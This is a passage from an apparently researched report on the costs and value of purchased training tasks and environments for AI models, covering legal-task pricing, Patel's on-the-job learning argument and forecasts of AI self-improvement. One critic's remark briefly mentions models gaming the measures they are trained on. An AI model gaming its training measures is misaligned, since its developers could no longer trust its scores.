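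A company can still use the example above to judge a quote. A service replaces the computing and much of the engineering, which together cost the first company about $278,000, but not the tasks, which cost $0.4–$4 million. A quote far above $278,000 is hard to justify for a company that could do the work itself. Many can't, because the training needs skilled researchers and complicated infrastructure. According to the guide, there is also an awkward gap in the market, because companies with strong technical teams should be able to train their own models and companies without them are harder to help.

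#### Waiting for the next general model

Waiting for better general models costs nothing directly, and in 2026 it would often have worked. By September the best general model was far ahead of the one Mercor had trained, even allowing for the change in the test. Redwood Research argued in 2025 that a substantial part of recent progress came from AI companies acquiring better environments. A law firm that waits therefore benefits from legal tasks that AI companies have paid for.

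The case for training an open model then depends mainly on running costs. If tasks cost $1,000 each, the first company spends about $2.3 million in all. At the February prices, each attempt saves about $19 compared with Claude Opus 4.6, so the company needs about 120,000 attempts to recover that. A firm with 1,000 lawyers who each use the model once every working day would make that many attempts in about six months, while a firm with 50 would need nearly ten years. Both calculations assume that the cheaper model's answers are equally useful, which Mercor's scores make doubtful, and that the general model's price doesn't fall.

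Waiting for a better general model is less likely to help with knowledge that never leaves the company. A general model may learn merger law from purchased training tasks, but it won't learn which clauses one firm's partners always reject. Brown compares this to the choice between hiring the smartest person in history and keeping someone with 30 years at the company. But the partners' preferences might fit in a short document that the model can read, and writing it would be much cheaper than training.

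### If models could learn on the job, would anyone buy tasks?

AI companies pay to train models in advance on the kinds of software and habits that a new lawyer learns while working at a firm. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argued that there is little point in building environments to teach models Excel or web browsing if they will soon learn by themselves on the job. He thought the2 companies' spending showed that they expected models to keep learning poorly outside training, which would mean that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI able to do nearly all office work, isn't close.

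Patel's example was a biologist who looks at slides and decides whether a dot is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that a model could easily be taught to do this. Patel objected that every laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that jobs contain hundreds of such small judgements. The cost model supports his objection, since even 100 tasks at $1,000 each would cost $100,000, which is far too much for one small part of one biologist's job.

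Patel considered two counterarguments. One is that teaching a skill once is cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it separately. He accepted this for common tools such as browsers, but thought people who make this argument underestimate how much of a job is specific to one company. The other is that AI companies only need to train an excellent AI researcher, which can then work out how to make models learn as people do. He found it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve that problem. He added that an AI researcher doesn't need a consultant's skill with slides, so the companies must have had other reasons for teaching it.

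#### The replies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the main argument in a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said that Anthropic wants enough variety in its environments for the model to handle work it hasn't practised, and isn't trying to cover every skill. He compared this to the early history of language models, when GPT-1 was trained on a narrow range of literary text and didn't do well on other kinds, but GPT-2 began to generalise after training on a broad sample of the internet.

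The experiments on carry-over give this a little support. Surge's model improved on a varied set of unfamiliar tasks, while Xi and colleagues' models gained little outside their training environments. Neither study used anything like the variety that Amodei has in mind. Patel himself later called it an open question whether spending a trillion dollars on environments, instead of billions, would produce a general intelligence.

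Another reply is that the companies' spending is weak evidence of their long-term expectations. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview, argues that training on more data works now and learning on the fly doesn't. A reader of the Dwarkesh Podcast site suggested that OpenAI might have hired former Wall Street staff to build a near-term product for rich customers, which needn't be part of its plan for reaching AGI.

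The sums make this reply convincing. At the top of the price range, a leading company would spend $8.8 million on legal tasks and computing. If better legal skills attracted 3,700 customers paying $200 a month, the company would recover that amount within a year, before running costs. The purchase could make sense even if the company expected on-the-job learning to make the tasks worthless soon afterwards.

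A second reader proposed testing whether models trained in more environments pick up unfamiliar tasks faster, without further training. Studies of how the number of environments affects models don't answer this, because they mostly measure how well a model does on new tasks, not how quickly it improves while working on them.

In a September discussion hosted by Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra said that reinforcement learning already generalises in practice. He thought it possible, but unlikely, that models would become extremely good at anything people put into an environment while a gap remained between environments and real work.

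Patel's June essay describes how the market might change if models did learn at work. After a week with a user, a model might build a simulation of that user's job, practise in it and update its weights. Patel calls this "dreaming" and stresses that it is speculative. It would replace some of the experts' labour with computing, but the company would pay for that computing separately for each user instead of spreading the cost of one training run across all users.

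#### Patel's change of mind

Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026) that he now expected superintelligence by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have put it at least most of a decade away. He had watched AI go from struggling with school maths competitions to solving a Millennium Prize problem, and concluded that its progress in AI research would be similar. Researchers can measure whether a new method makes training more efficient, so models can try many ideas and keep those that work. He also cited the testing organisation METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic and found that progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the company's use of AI.

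Patel has changed his mind about the second counterargument, the one about training an AI researcher first. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), published later that month, he still maintained that poor basic learning abilities hold models back and that they are worse than people at almost everything. He said a model can solve a famous mathematics problem but can't replace his video editor. But he now thinks that very good AI researchers could overcome this weakness without first having to be good at every other job.

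One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that somebody still has to turn vague goals into measures that models can't game, and that much of this is done through data and environments. Patel replied with a study he had funded on pre-training progress from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of that progress than better model designs did, but the data had improved mainly through filtering and AI-generated text, which AI researchers can handle without expertise in other fields. His answer is good for pre-training but weaker for legal tasks, where the data includes a lawyer's judgement of what a correct memo must contain.

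Ege Erdil, who co-wrote Mechanize's argument for expensive tasks, expects slower change. In a debate published by Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself past every human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040. A buyer who accepts Patel's forecast should want a set of tasks to pay for itself within a year or two. If Erdil is right, worlds and tests built around a company's own work could stay useful for much longer, although the individual tasks would still need replacing as models mastered them.
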